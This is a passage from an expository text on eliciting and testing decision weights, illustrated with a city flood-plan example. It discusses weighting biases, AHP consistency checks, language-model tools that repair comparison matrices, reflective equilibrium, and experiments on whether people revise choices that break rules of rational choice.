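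Marttunen and colleagues give an example in which one main goal has two parts and another has five. If all seven parts matter equally, the second goal needs 2.5 times the weight of the first, but people who are thinking about "the environment" and "the economy" may not notice that. In about a third of the sets of weights, the main goals with the most and the fewest parts had received roughly equal totals. Some of these weights may be sincere, as Marttunen and colleagues acknowledge, because it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether a weight reflects an opinion or is a side effect of how the list was divided.

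They also looked for the *equalizing bias*, a supposed tendency to give every goal about the same weight, and found no evidence of it. Among 96 sets of weights with two to four main goals, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5% had nearly equal weights. Most earlier evidence for this bias came from experiments on dividing up money or probabilities, which may not carry over to weights. People with a real stake in a decision may also have clearer preferences than students in an experiment. The sample has limits because they chose the applications partly for variety and many of the sets were group averages. Still, the results give an advisor little reason to suspect that principals' weights are generally too even. When the weights are exactly equal, an advisor can reasonably ask why, but there may be a good reason, as there was for the animal health tool that Montibeller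 helped to build.

The advisor can easily check for splitting by asking about the whole as well as the parts. By the official's points, averting deaths of all kinds matters twice as much as saving $100m. If the official agrees, the new weights stand and the old ones were wrong. If the official thinks the old ratio of 5 to 3 was right, the two kinds of death should share 50 points. Pöyhönen recommends asking such questions throughout the weighting. For long lists, Marttunen and colleagues suggest comparing the highest and lowest weights across the whole list, and considering whether to simplify any list of more than 15 goals.

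### Goals that nobody listed

People leave out many of their own goals when they list them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down every objective they could think of that had mattered, or should have mattered, in choosing a business school. The students then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of 28 and matched the ticked items to what they had written. On average, the 62 students who completed the task correctly had written down 6.0 of the objectives they ticked and recognized another 7.6 only when they saw the list.

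People can be tempted to tick things they hardly care about on a long list, so Bond and colleagues also had the students rank their ten most important objectives. On average, the students had failed to write down four of the ten. Most of them (71%) had missed at least one of their top five, and 10% had missed the most important one, though all of them had recently made this choice. Bond and colleagues found similar results with students who were choosing a summer internship at the time, and in a case study of executives setting a technology company's objectives.

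Omitting a goal can change the recommendation, as leaving out the displaced households did in the flood case. Checking the three existing weights, however carefully, would not have revealed the gap. An advisor can check for omissions as Bond and colleagues did, by letting the principal list goals before showing them a longer list. A language model can write the longer list for almost any decision.

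An AI advisor can also look for goals in other people's experience. *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that has a language model draw up criteria for a purchase, then searches product reviews for topics the criteria don't cover. In one example, a buyer of office printers reads that a driver stopped working after an update and realizes that compatibility is essential. In the paper's two case studies, the model's first set of criteria covered less than 60% of the review passages. The uncovered passages may not concern anything the buyer cares about, so the program lets the buyer decide which new criteria to add.

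### Weights that change over time

If an advisor asks again next month, the official may well give different weights. In *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods*, Lienert, Duygan and Zheng (2016) asked stakeholders in a Swiss water infrastructure decision the same weighting questions at two different times. The weights changed under both methods they compared, but they changed less under swing weighting, which people found slightly harder than the other method.

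In the Swiss case, the recommendation changed much less than the weights did. One unconventional, decentralized system came first or second among six alternatives in 92% of the surveys and interviews. An advisor can therefore check stability by asking the weighting questions twice and comparing the rankings of the options as well as the weights. The flood official's ranking is more sensitive, since raising the weight on deaths from 0.50 to 0.53 is enough to put Plan B ahead of Plan C. A change over time may also mean that the official has learned something, in which case the later weights are better and the advisor should use them.

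### Swing weighting and the trade-off check

Several of these errors have a common source, which is that the principal never compared definite amounts. Swing weighting makes the official do so. If sᵢ is the number of points for raising goal i from worst to best, its weight is:

wᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ

If the official gives 100 points to deaths and 60 to cost, that means saving $100m is worth 60% as much as averting 20 deaths, or the same as averting 12.

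A trade-off question asks for that 12 directly. The advisor describes an imaginary plan that costs $100m, averts no deaths and keeps no wetland. A second plan costs $200m, also keeps no wetland, and averts x deaths. The official raises x until the two plans seem equally good. At that point the saving and the averted deaths must have the same value:

w(cost) = w(deaths) × v(x)

On a linear scale v(x) is x/20, so an answer of 12 makes the weight on cost 0.6 times the weight on deaths. An answer of 8 to a similar comparison between wetland and deaths makes the weight on wetland 0.4 times the weight on deaths. Since the weights add up to 1, the weight on deaths is 1 / (1 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5. Two answers fix all three weights, so any further question is a consistency check. For example, the official's two answers imply that keeping 500 hectares is worth about $67m. If the official says $20m when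 asked, either at least one of the three answers has to change or the model doesn't fit.

If the official says $15m per averted death instead of $8.3m, the weight on cost falls to a third of the weight on deaths. If the ratio of the cost weight to the wetland weight stays the same, the weights are 0.64 for deaths, 0.21 for cost and 0.14 for wetland, and Plan A ranks first.

But the $15m doesn't determine all three weights. The official might instead want to keep the original 5 to 2 ratio between the weights on deaths and wetland. That gives weights of about 0.58, 0.19 and 0.23, and Plan A wins by only 0.58 to 0.56. An advisor that corrected the weights itself would have to make this choice for the official.

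The $15m figure does not deserve more trust just because it came second. Morton and Fasolo describe studies in which people would pay similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. They suggest that feelings play a large part in such answers, and that few people feel a hundred times worse about a hundred times as many dead birds. An official who thinks about one death may likewise name a generous sum without multiplying it by the number of deaths. At $15m each, 20 deaths come to $300m, whereas the swing weights imply about $167m. The advisor can show the official both totals, and the official may then prefer to revise the $15m.

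Trade-off questions are also prone to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the number they start from. The official who raises x from zero may therefore stop too soon. Stopping at 10 instead of 12 would reduce the weight on cost from 0.6 to 0.5 times the weight on deaths. Sun and colleagues tested this with 336 participants and an imaginary choice of apartment, and found that anchoring significantly affected the weights. Their remedy is to compare every goal with the most important one and then with the least important one. Anchoring shifts the weights in different directions in the two sets of questions, and combining the answers reduced the bias.

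Fischer found another difference in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*: trade-off questions gave the most important goal more weight than either of the other methods did. Psychologists have described a *prominence effect*, in which the most prominent goal gets too much weight. Anderson and Clemen, in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, tried to prevent it by teaching people to think about trade-offs before asking for any that count:

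1. In training, the person applies values supplied by the analyst to tasks that have nothing to do with the decision.
2. In practice, the person uses the same techniques on a familiar decision of their own.
3. In application, the person turns to the real decision.

Two managers of oyster habitat tested the procedure, and their final weights appeared to be free of the prominence effect, but two people are too few to show that it works in general. Pöyhönen also reports small, preliminary experiments in which people who learned more about the method showed less bias. If preferences form during the questioning, it makes sense to improve the conditions in which they form. But the training takes much longer than a single checking question, so it suits a major decision such as a flood plan better than a minor one such as which printer to buy.

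Keeney lists 12 common mistakes in making value trade-offs and ways to avoid them. According to Marttunen and colleagues, he also observes that people tend to give environmental and social goals more weight than economic ones because they consider them morally more important. Their own applications show the same pattern, with average weights of 0.38 for environmental goals and 0.22 for economic ones. But many of the people who set those weights came from groups with environmental or social concerns, and few of them would have had to pay for the projects. Some high weights on wetlands therefore reflect people's actual values, which an advisor would be wrongly correcting if it treated every such weight as a mistake.

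### What the consistency ratio measures

The best-known numerical check comes from the mathematician Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, which Marttunen and colleagues found in 20 of their 61 applications. The principal compares the goals in pairs, usually on a scale from 1 ("equally important") to 9 ("extremely more important"). The answers form a matrix in which aᵢⱼ says how many times as important goal i is as goal j. They are perfectly consistent if every direct comparison equals the product of the indirect ones:

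aᵢₖ = aᵢⱼ × aⱼₖ

If deaths are twice as important as cost, and cost is three times as important as wetland, deaths should be six times as important as wetland. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, set out how the check works. The weights come from the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of positive numbers w that satisfies Aw = λw for the largest possible λ. With n goals, λ equals n if the answers are perfectly consistent and exceeds it otherwise. Saaty's consistency index measures the excess, and his consistency ratio divides the index by RI, the average index of random matrices of the same size:

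CI = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

CR = CI / RI

For three goals, the random index (RI) is about 0.58. The usual rule is to accept a matrix if its consistency ratio is at most 0.1, and *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) follows it.

An advisor might be tempted to test the official's weights by turning them into such a matrix:

| | Deaths | Cost | Wetland |
|---|---|---|---|
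| Deaths | 1 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Cost | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Wetland | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1 |

Since 1.67 × 1.5 = 2.5, λ is exactly 3 and the consistency ratio is 0, which indicates perfect consistency. Any three weights, even 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, would give the same result, because ratios calculated from the same three numbers are always consistent. The official's $15m conflicts with the 1.67, but the consistency ratio can't detect the conflict because the $15m isn't in the matrix. It also can't detect range neglect if the official ignores the ranges in every comparison, and pairwise comparisons in Saaty's method typically leave the ranges out.

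Putting the $15m into the matrix helps less than one might expect. At that price, averting 20 deaths is worth three times as much as saving $100m, so the 1.67 becomes 3 while the other two comparisons stay the same. The indirect comparison of deaths with wetland is now 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, and the direct one is still 2.5. For three goals, λ has a simple formula:

λ = 1 + t + 1/t, where t³ = 4.5 / 2.5 = 1.8

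This gives λ = 3.039 and a consistency ratio of about 0.03, well within the limit. The official could have named any price from about $3m to $23m per death without failing the test. The conflict that decides between Plan A and Plan C is too small to push the ratio over the limit.

The rule becomes much stricter as the number of items to compare grows. When *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (2025) applied it to larger simulated matrices that resembled human answers, the share that passed fell sharply. A fixed limit of 0.1 is therefore a poor guide to whether an inconsistency matters. An advisor does better to check whether the recommended option depends on how the conflict is resolved.

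### Programs that repair the answers

In 2025 and 2026, researchers described several systems in which a language model makes the comparisons. In *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025), a model simulates the experts whose judgments fill the matrix, because collecting real judgments takes too much time and effort. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) uses no judgments and computes the comparisons from distances in the data. Its matrices are consistent by design, which again shows that a perfect consistency ratio is weak evidence of anyone's values.

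Models are often inconsistent too, so several systems repair the models' matrices automatically. In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), He, Smirnov and colleagues have a model weigh criteria for judging other models' answers. If the consistency ratio exceeds 0.15, their program overwrites comparisons that differ too much from what the others imply. If that fails, it generates the comparisons again. Yang and colleagues instead have the model reconsider every pair in light of its earlier reasons, and keep the new matrix only if it is more consistent. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes a procedure by Vahidnia in which several copies of a model act as experts. The procedure discards outliers and moves the remaining weights towards the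 average until the group's agreement stabilizes.

All of these programs repair judgments that a model made, so they don't override anyone's stated priorities. A program that did the same to a person's answers would be changing that person's stated values. Even when they repair only a model's judgments, the programs can give bad weights. *Doc2AHP* (2026), which has a "leader" model constrain the weights that a panel of "expert" models produces, argues that blind numerical adjustment ignores whether the result makes sense.

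Wu and colleagues' program comes close to this. A language model builds its first matrices. Of the 117 they tested, 67 met the limit of 0.1 before repair, and all 117 did afterwards. When users then drag a bar to change a weight, the program converts the new weights into Saaty's whole numbers and their reciprocals, applies the same repair if the ratio is too high, and calculates the final weights from the result. The screen shows users the weights before and after.

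Even rounding the ratios to whole numbers can change which plan wins. The flood official's ratios of 1.67, 2.5 and 1.5 would become 2, 3 and 2, the nearest values on a logarithmic scale. The weights would then be about 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, and Plan B would win instead of Plan C. The matrix would still pass with a consistency ratio below 0.01, so an official who didn't look at the marks would have no reason to suspect an error.

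A real conflict between two answers makes the problem worse. Suppose the official had said $30m per death. Deaths would then be six times as important as cost, and the consistency ratio would be 0.16, which is above both limits. A repair program could restore the 1.67, which makes Plan C win again, or keep the 6 and overwrite one of the other comparisons, which makes Plan A win. There would be no numerical reason to prefer one repair to another, because with only three goals each comparison is equally far from what the other two imply. The programmer's choice of repair rule would therefore determine how much the city pays to avert a death.

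With the official's actual answer of $15m, the matrix passes the consistency check and no repair begins, but the calculation still replaces the official's two conflicting prices with a compromise. The eigenvector gives weights of about 0.58, 0.23 and 0.19, which imply $12.3m per death, a price the official never gave. Plan A would win because of this compromise, which nobody proposed, and the official would see only that the weights were consistent. That may be acceptable for small slips in a long list of comparisons, provided that the advisor reports it. It is not acceptable when the choice of plan depends on which price is used, because the official doesn't know that there is a conflict to resolve.

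Wu and colleagues also offer a second mode that avoids this. It picks out the criteria whose comparisons conflict, shows each direct comparison beside the value the other comparisons imply, and lets the user change whichever seems wrong. For the flood official, the display would show $15m beside $8.3m.

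## Testing weights on concrete cases

An official who can't put a price on an averted death may still know which of two plans the city should build. A *case test* uses this knowledge. The advisor describes a concrete choice, asks the principal which option is right, and compares the answer with the option that scores higher under the weights. If they differ, either the weights or the principal's answer may be wrong.

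### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers call this way of settling such disagreements *reflective equilibrium*. Nelson Goodman described it for logic in 1955, in a passage that Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes. People amend a rule if it leads to an inference they won't accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they won't amend. John Rawls applied the method to ethics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person adjusts general principles and judgments to each other until the two are consistent. Rawls treats even the firmest convictions as only "provisional fixed points." In the flood case, the weights correspond to the principles.

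Rawls starts from *considered judgments*, which people make when they are calm, reasonably well informed, and without anything to gain or lose. An official who answers the morning after a fatal flood, or who owns a house on the river, doesn't meet those conditions. Rawls would also discard judgments made with hesitation. Joseph Raz objected that people are likely to give up a judgment they have little confidence in once they reflect, but that this is no reason to exclude it at the start. An advisor can follow Raz by asking how sure the official is and keeping the judgment even if the official is unsure.

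The official's judgment about the case also has to be independent of the weights. If the screen already shows $8.3m per averted death, the official may just multiply, and the answer will agree with the weights without being evidence for them. The advisor should therefore ask about the case before showing what the value model recommends.

### The $30m case

Suppose the advisor asks the official to choose between two imaginary plans that keep the same amount of wetland. The second costs $30m more and prevents three more deaths.

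| Imaginary plan | Deaths averted | Cost | Wetland kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | 10 (0.50) | $130m (0.70) | 250 ha (0.5) | 0.250 + 0.210 + 0.100 = 0.560 |
| Safer | 13 (0.65) | $160m (0.40) | 250 ha (0.5) | 0.325 + 0.120 + 0.100 = 0.545 |

The value model recommends the cheaper plan, but the official chooses the safer one. For the model to agree, three deaths out of the range of 20 must count for at least as much as $30m out of the range of $100m:

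w(deaths) × 3/20 ≥ w(cost) × 30/100

The weight on deaths must therefore be at least twice the weight on cost, which puts the price of an averted death at $10m or more. If cost and wetland keep their ratio of 3 to 2, the weight on cost is 0.6 × (1 − w(deaths)), and so:

w(deaths) ≥ 1.2 / 2.2 ≈ 0.545

At exactly that weight, Plan B scores 0.555, Plan A 0.545 and Plan C 0.536. B stays ahead until the weight on deaths reaches about 0.556 (or $10.4m per death), above which A scores highest. The official's answer rules out Plan C but not A or B. A second case could narrow the choice further. If the official would also pay $33m to prevent the three deaths, they value preventing each one at $11m or more, which makes A the best plan.

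A case test asks the official only to choose between two plans, which is easier than giving the exact amount a trade-off question asks for, but the answer provides only a limit. The limit also doesn't determine how the third weight changes. If the official would rather keep the 5 to 2 ratio between deaths and wetland, C ties with B at $10m and loses to B above that, but A doesn't overtake B until $12.5m.

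### Ways to repair the conflict

The simplest fix is to change the weights. Perhaps the official chose 0.5 because it was a round number, and on reflection thinks $10m per death is closer to what the city should pay. Weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 would match that judgment, and Plan B would rank first.

The official can also change the judgment. Suppose they remember refusing, a year ago, to spend $9m on a hospital unit that would have averted one death, and still think they were right. Paying $10m per death averted by flood protection now looks hard to defend. If the official withdraws the judgment, the weights stay the same and Plan C remains first.

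Sometimes both are sound and the table lacks a goal. The official may have imagined the three extra people as care home residents who couldn't escape a flood by themselves, and may especially want to protect such people. At the stated weights, three averted deaths are worth 0.075 points and $30m is worth 0.09. A new goal of protecting these people would have to add at least the missing 0.015 points, equivalent to $5m. The official could then keep valuing each averted death among everyone else at $8.3m. The engineers would have to work out how many such people each plan protects before anyone could say which plan is best.

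A fourth possibility is that no weights fit the official's answers, because the goals interact. To check, the advisor can ask the $30m question twice, first with both plans keeping all 500 hectares of wetland and then with both keeping none. In an additive model, the wetland adds the same amount to both plans' scores, so it can't affect the choice. But the official may say yes the first time and no the second, because a city that has lost its marsh will need the $30m to build a new one. If both preferences are clear, the first requires the weight on deaths to be more than twice the weight on cost, and the second requires it to be less than twice. No weight can meet both requirements, so the model needs a term that links money to wetland.

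The official may also refuse to trade something at all. Suppose part of the wetland is a burial ground that the city must not destroy, whatever the gain. Giving wetland a larger weight won't guarantee this, because a big enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh it. The advisor should instead treat protecting the burial ground as a constraint. If Plan A, which keeps no wetland, would destroy it and the other two plans would not, the constraint rules out A. B then ranks above C, based on the official's answer to the $30m case.

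Some people say that certain things can't be traded off against others. Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* mentions philosophers who hold that human life or free speech is "sacred" and doesn't belong on the same scale as pleasure or economic efficiency. Chang points out that things without a common unit can still be compared, since a lifetime achievement does more for a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie. An official who says "you can't put a number on a burial ground" may therefore still be willing to give it up to save 20 lives. The advisor should ask about a choice like that before treating the remark as a constraint.

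### Hard choices

All these repairs assume the official can rank the plans once the model is right. Chang thinks people often can't, and that this needn't be a failing. In what she calls a hard choice, one option is better in some respects and the other in different respects, yet neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Her main example is a choice between careers in law and philosophy.

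Suppose the official has studied Plans A and C carefully and judges neither to be better. The advisor then describes a version of A that costs $5m less, which is clearly an improvement on A. If A and C were equally good, the improved A would be better than C, but the official still can't say that it is. A is then neither better than C, nor worse, nor equally good. Chang calls this the *Small Improvement Argument*.

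No set of weights can reproduce that pattern. The value model gives each plan a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If the weights made A and C tie, saving $5m on A would put it ahead. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) makes this point about AI systems in general, arguing that combining several objectives into one score presupposes that every pair of options can be ranked. Listing only the options that no other option beats on every goal doesn't help either. All three flood plans would be on that list, and such a list can contain two options that are equally good, two that are hard to compare, or two of which one is obviously better.

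Chang thinks the options in a hard choice are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable and the difference between them is real, but it favors neither. Some philosophers think instead that one option is better and people just don't know which. Wang rejects this position and describes it as a minority view. Chang also argues for parity using a chain of small changes, but Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument is most plausibly a version of the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap.

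An advisor can't settle this dispute by offering a $5m discount, because an official who is merely unsure whether an averted death is worth $8m or $11m would react the same way as one for whom the plans are on a par. The difference matters for the advisor's next step, since more facts or cases may help the first official but won't help the second.

Chang thinks that someone whose options are on a par can do one of two things. They can *commit* to a feature of one option, such as the financial security of a legal career, and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. Or they can *drift* into an option, perhaps because it is the easiest. An official who accepts Plan C because it scored 0.57 against 0.55 may have drifted without noticing that they could commit. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognize hard choices. According to *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview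 in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she wants machines to present these choices to people, because forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts their value.

Wang agrees that AI systems built as optimizers can't identify hard choices, but criticizes Chang for not saying what kind of AI she means or exactly what goes wrong when a system can't identify them. Language models are a special case because they can consider several objectives and call a choice hard. An advisor built on one could tell the official that the weights slightly favor C, that the official's own judgment doesn't, and that the city has to decide what it wants to stand for.

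### Who picks the cases, and how

Judgments about cases depend on details that should make no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases affected even professional philosophers. Neither expertise nor time to reflect reduced the effect. Vividness has a similar influence. People judge it worse to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than to kill someone by diverting the trolley. The philosopher Peter Singer suggests that this is because evolution prepared them to react to killing at close quarters, and he sees no moral significance in that. The flood official might likewise pay more to save "three children on Mill Lane" than to prevent "three deaths".

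Singer concludes that ethics shouldn't rely on such judgments. The usual reply is that wide reflective equilibrium includes arguments and scientific findings as well as principles and cases, so a person who learns that vividness distorts judgments can discount the judgments it affects. Singer objects that a method that absorbs every criticism is "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon answers that the method does exclude the idea that any class of judgments is justified, or worthless, before reflection starts.

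Scanlon's position is the more useful one for an advisor. Testing weights would be pointless if they always took precedence over judgments about cases, and there would be little point in having weights if they never did. Weights are subject to their own biases, such as neglect of the range, so there is no general reason to trust them more than judgments about cases. But in some conflicts they do deserve more trust. For example, an official who pays $15m to avert a death that would make the news but refuses to pay $5m to avert one that wouldn't could avert more deaths with the same money by using a single price.

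The choice of cases can also affect the result. Under the value model with the stated weights, preventing three deaths is not worth $30m. If the official refuses to pay, the weights stay the same, and if the official agrees, the weight on deaths goes up. Because this case can never lower that weight, asking every official only this question would bias the average weight on deaths upwards, as would questioning only the officials with low weights.

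A balanced pair of cases fixes this. The second case would prevent the same three deaths for $20m, or about $6.7m each, which is acceptable under the value model. The table assumes that the weights on cost and wetland stay in a 3 to 2 ratio.

| Pay $20m for three deaths? | Pay $30m for three deaths? | Implied price per death | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | At most $6.7m | C |
| Yes | No | $6.7m to $10m | C up to about $9.2m, then B |
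| Yes | Yes | At least $10m | B up to about $10.4m, then A |
| No | Yes | No price fits | Ask what differed between the cases |

Answers of yes and then no are consistent with the official's original weights. The order of the two cases can still affect the answers, since $20m may look cheap to someone who has just considered $30m. Varying the order across officials would balance this error on average, but the order could still affect each official's answers. Rawls accepted that the course of reflection may affect the views a person ends up with.

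The principal can also supply the cases. An official has probably decided on road crossings, fire stations and hospital units, and knows how those decisions turned out. The advisor didn't write these cases, so it couldn't have slanted them. Baderin similarly proposes that philosophers test their theories against the public's judgments, because those are independent of the theories. Past decisions aren't perfect evidence, since people remember some better than others, and a council may have rejected a crossing because the budget had run out.

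### Weights inferred from many choices

With enough cases, an analyst can infer a person's weights from their choices instead of asking for them. Zheng and Lienert (2018), in *Stakeholder interviews with two MAVT preference elicitation philosophies*, tried both approaches with the same ten people in a Swiss wastewater decision. In the first interviews, participants set weights using a variant of swing weighting and separately described how their satisfaction varied with the level of each objective. In the second, they compared pairs of hypothetical options as wholes, and a linear program calculated the weights and value scales for 19 objectives from their answers.

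The two methods gave similar best options among six real alternatives. However, individuals' preferences sometimes differed rather a lot between the two methods, which Zheng and Lienert explain largely by people constructing their preferences as they answered. Agreement on the best option is reassuring for that decision, but it doesn't show that people held either set of weights before the interviews. Everyone did the interviews in the same order, so learning between them may explain part of the difference.

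A good fit also doesn't show that the choices were consistent. Dias, Oliveira and Sarabando inferred value functions from people's choices among vehicle technologies. Respondents often contradicted themselves, yet the inferred functions reproduced their choices with a relatively small error. If an advisor gave the flood official only the best-fitting weights, it would hide the contradictions, which the official most needs to see.

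### Systems that reflect by dialogue

Language models make it possible to discuss each case with the principal. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that learns what a person means by a value such as "respectful". It works in four steps:

1. The system sorts examples of an agent's behavior into clusters and shows the person the most typical example from each. The person says whether the behavior is respectful, and why.
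2. A language model guesses which features the person is using and suggests others to consider. The person responds, and may go back and revise the earlier answers.
3. The system looks for the example it is least sure about and asks the person to judge that one too. If p is the probability it gives to "respectful" and q the probability it gives to "disrespectful", its uncertainty is 1 − |p − q|.
4. A language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new examples as that person would.

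This procedure partly addresses the worry about who picks the cases, because it selects them first for variety and then for uncertainty. An advisor that did the same for the flood official would ask about prices near $9.2m and $10.4m, where the best plan changes. But the language model still determines which features are suggested.

In the first study, 21 participants judged whether an agent picking apples in a small grid world behaved respectfully. Each agent in that world owned an orchard. In the second, nine participants judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car had to harm one group or another. After the dialogue, which took 16 to 18 minutes on average, each participant labeled 50 scenarios. Blair and colleagues compared the system's predictions with those of a version that also collected judgments and explanations but had no reflective dialogue.

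| Study | With reflection | Without reflection | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behavior, 21 people | 68% | 59% | 9 points (5 to 13) |
| Self-driving car, 9 people | 65% | 53% | 12 points (4 to 27) |

The first row gives balanced accuracy, which weights respectful and disrespectful cases equally and would be 50% for random guesses. The gain in the first study is fairly convincing, but the second study is too small to estimate its gain with much precision. In the car study, simple neural networks did better than dialogue, reaching 79%, but they were trained on 30 labels from each person, while the dialogue system used only six examples.

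These figures measure predictive accuracy, not whether reflection improved anyone's values. Participants labeled the test scenarios after the dialogue, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. If the language model persuades someone to care about a feature, and that person then uses it in labeling, the system's accuracy goes up. Blair and colleagues didn't collect a full set of labels before the dialogue or ask people again weeks later. Either would have helped show whether the system had clarified the participants' views or supplied them. All the participants came from one university, and none set numerical weights.

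*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the official's situation, because its participants stated their priorities before facing concrete cases. Fifteen people aged 40 or over trained an AI agent to speak for them if they became too ill to decide about resuscitation. They chose their goals of care and rated, on two 1-to-10 scales, how they would balance a longer life against pain and against cost. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to a patient with weeks to live whose relatives disagreed. In each, they decided for themselves before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons, and they could revise their priorities before the next scenario.

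Nine of the 15 participants revised at least one priority. One woman lowered both of her ratings from 5 to 1 after a scenario about long dependency and a nursing home, explaining that resuscitation would be a "burdensome life-prolonging measure". Participants said scenario details influenced 57 of their 75 decisions. Some wanted more detail, such as how much they would suffer, and one disliked having to say yes or no when his answer depended on conditions. For such people, a mismatch between ratings and choices may show only that the scenario gave too little detail to judge.

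Participants agreed with the agent's recommendation in 65 of the 75 decisions, or 86.7%. The recommendation matched the person's own first decision in only 56 cases, about 75% of the total. In the other nine, the agent recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person accepted it after reading the reasons. These people may have been correcting a hasty judgment in light of their own priorities, as in reflective equilibrium, or they may equally have been deferring to a fluent explanation from an agent that the researchers had introduced as personalized.

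Sim and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified scenarios may have steered the answers, for instance by making the outcome of resuscitation look clearly poor. Their study had no comparison group that saw the scenarios without the agent, and each participant attended only one session. Asking the same people about the same scenarios a month later, without the agent's reasons, would have shown how many of the nine reversals lasted.

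## What people do when shown that their answers conflict

When the advisor shows the official the two conflicting prices for averting a death, $8.3m and $15m, the official may call one a mistake and correct it. An official who stands by both has knowingly departed from the linear scale's rule that every averted death counts equally.

Decision theorists have argued since the 1950s about whether choices that break a rule of rational choice are mistakes, mostly using choices between lotteries. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his own choices broke a rule he had proposed. He reversed his preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error". The economist Maurice Allais, who had set him the problem, thought people could reasonably choose as Savage had at first. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) calls a violation of a rule a mistake if the person would not maintain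 it after understanding what the rule implies for their choices. By that definition, an outsider can't identify a mistake from the conflict alone. The person has to see the conflict and be free to resolve it or leave it.

### Arguments for and against a rule

Savage's *sure-thing principle* holds that an outcome two options share should not affect the choice between them. If tickets 26 to 100 in a lottery pay the same under both options, only tickets 1 to 25 should matter. But many people take the safer option when the shared payment is a good prize, and the riskier one when it is nothing.

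In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether people would give up such choices after reading the case against them. People who had broken the rule read an argument for it, those who had followed it read an argument for breaking it, and everyone then chose again. Few of those who had broken the rule changed their choices. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the experiment had only 29 participants, who made hypothetical choices.

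Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. About two in five broke the rule before reading an argument, and about the same share broke it afterwards, but many individuals switched. Of the 60 people who had broken the rule, 32 followed it after reading Savage's case, while 31 of the 87 who had followed it adopted Allais's pattern after reading his. Anyone who saw only the 32 would have concluded that the argument had corrected their mistakes. An advisor that gives the official only the reasons for being consistent will see only the switches towards following the rule.

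### Rules that people picked for themselves

Someone who changes an answer after an expert has explained what is wrong with it may just be embarrassed. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid this by confronting people with rules they had picked themselves. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

1. They looked at 18 rules, which the experimenters illustrated with colored circles standing for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they said whether they wanted the experimenters to apply it for them in a later choice or preferred to make that choice themselves. Six were standard rules of decision theory, six were *control rules* that reversed the standard ones, and six were arbitrary.
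2. They made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The experimenters had selected lotteries that were likely to make people break the standard rules.
3. Whenever their choices conflicted with a rule they had picked, they saw both on one screen. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

On average, about 85% of participants picked each standard rule and about 10% picked each control rule, so they weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw. However, picking a rule did not help them follow it, since they broke the rules they had picked 30% of the time and the standard rules they hadn't picked 24% of the time. When shown that their lottery choices conflicted with a standard rule, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%.

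The results differed greatly from rule to rule. The last two columns below show how often people who saw a conflict changed their choices to fit the standard rule or its reverse.

| Rule | What it requires | Standard rule | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B | 78% | 14% |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | 66% | 0% |
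| Consistency | Someone who picks A over B once does so every time | 79% | 43% |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that two lotteries share doesn't change which is preferred | 55% | 25% |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is preferred | 34% | 24% |
| First-order stochastic dominance | A lottery with a better chance of exceeding any given prize is preferred | 29% | 44% |

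Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed these data. The original comparison pooled all six rules, which gave more influence to people with many conflicts and to rules with many questions. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated a revision rate for each person and rule. They found a clear difference in revision rates between the standard rule and its reverse for only two of the six, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

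They then tested independence of irrelevant alternatives alone in an online experiment with 451 Americans. The rule was picked by 78% of participants and its reverse by 51%, compared with 83% and 12% in the laboratory. On average, people who had broken the rule revised 21% of their violations, against 7% for the reverse, compared with 71% and 17% in the laboratory. The effect therefore holds up for this rule, but online participants left most of their violations unchanged. Since about half of them had picked a rule designed to be unappealing, many may not have read the rules carefully or understood them.

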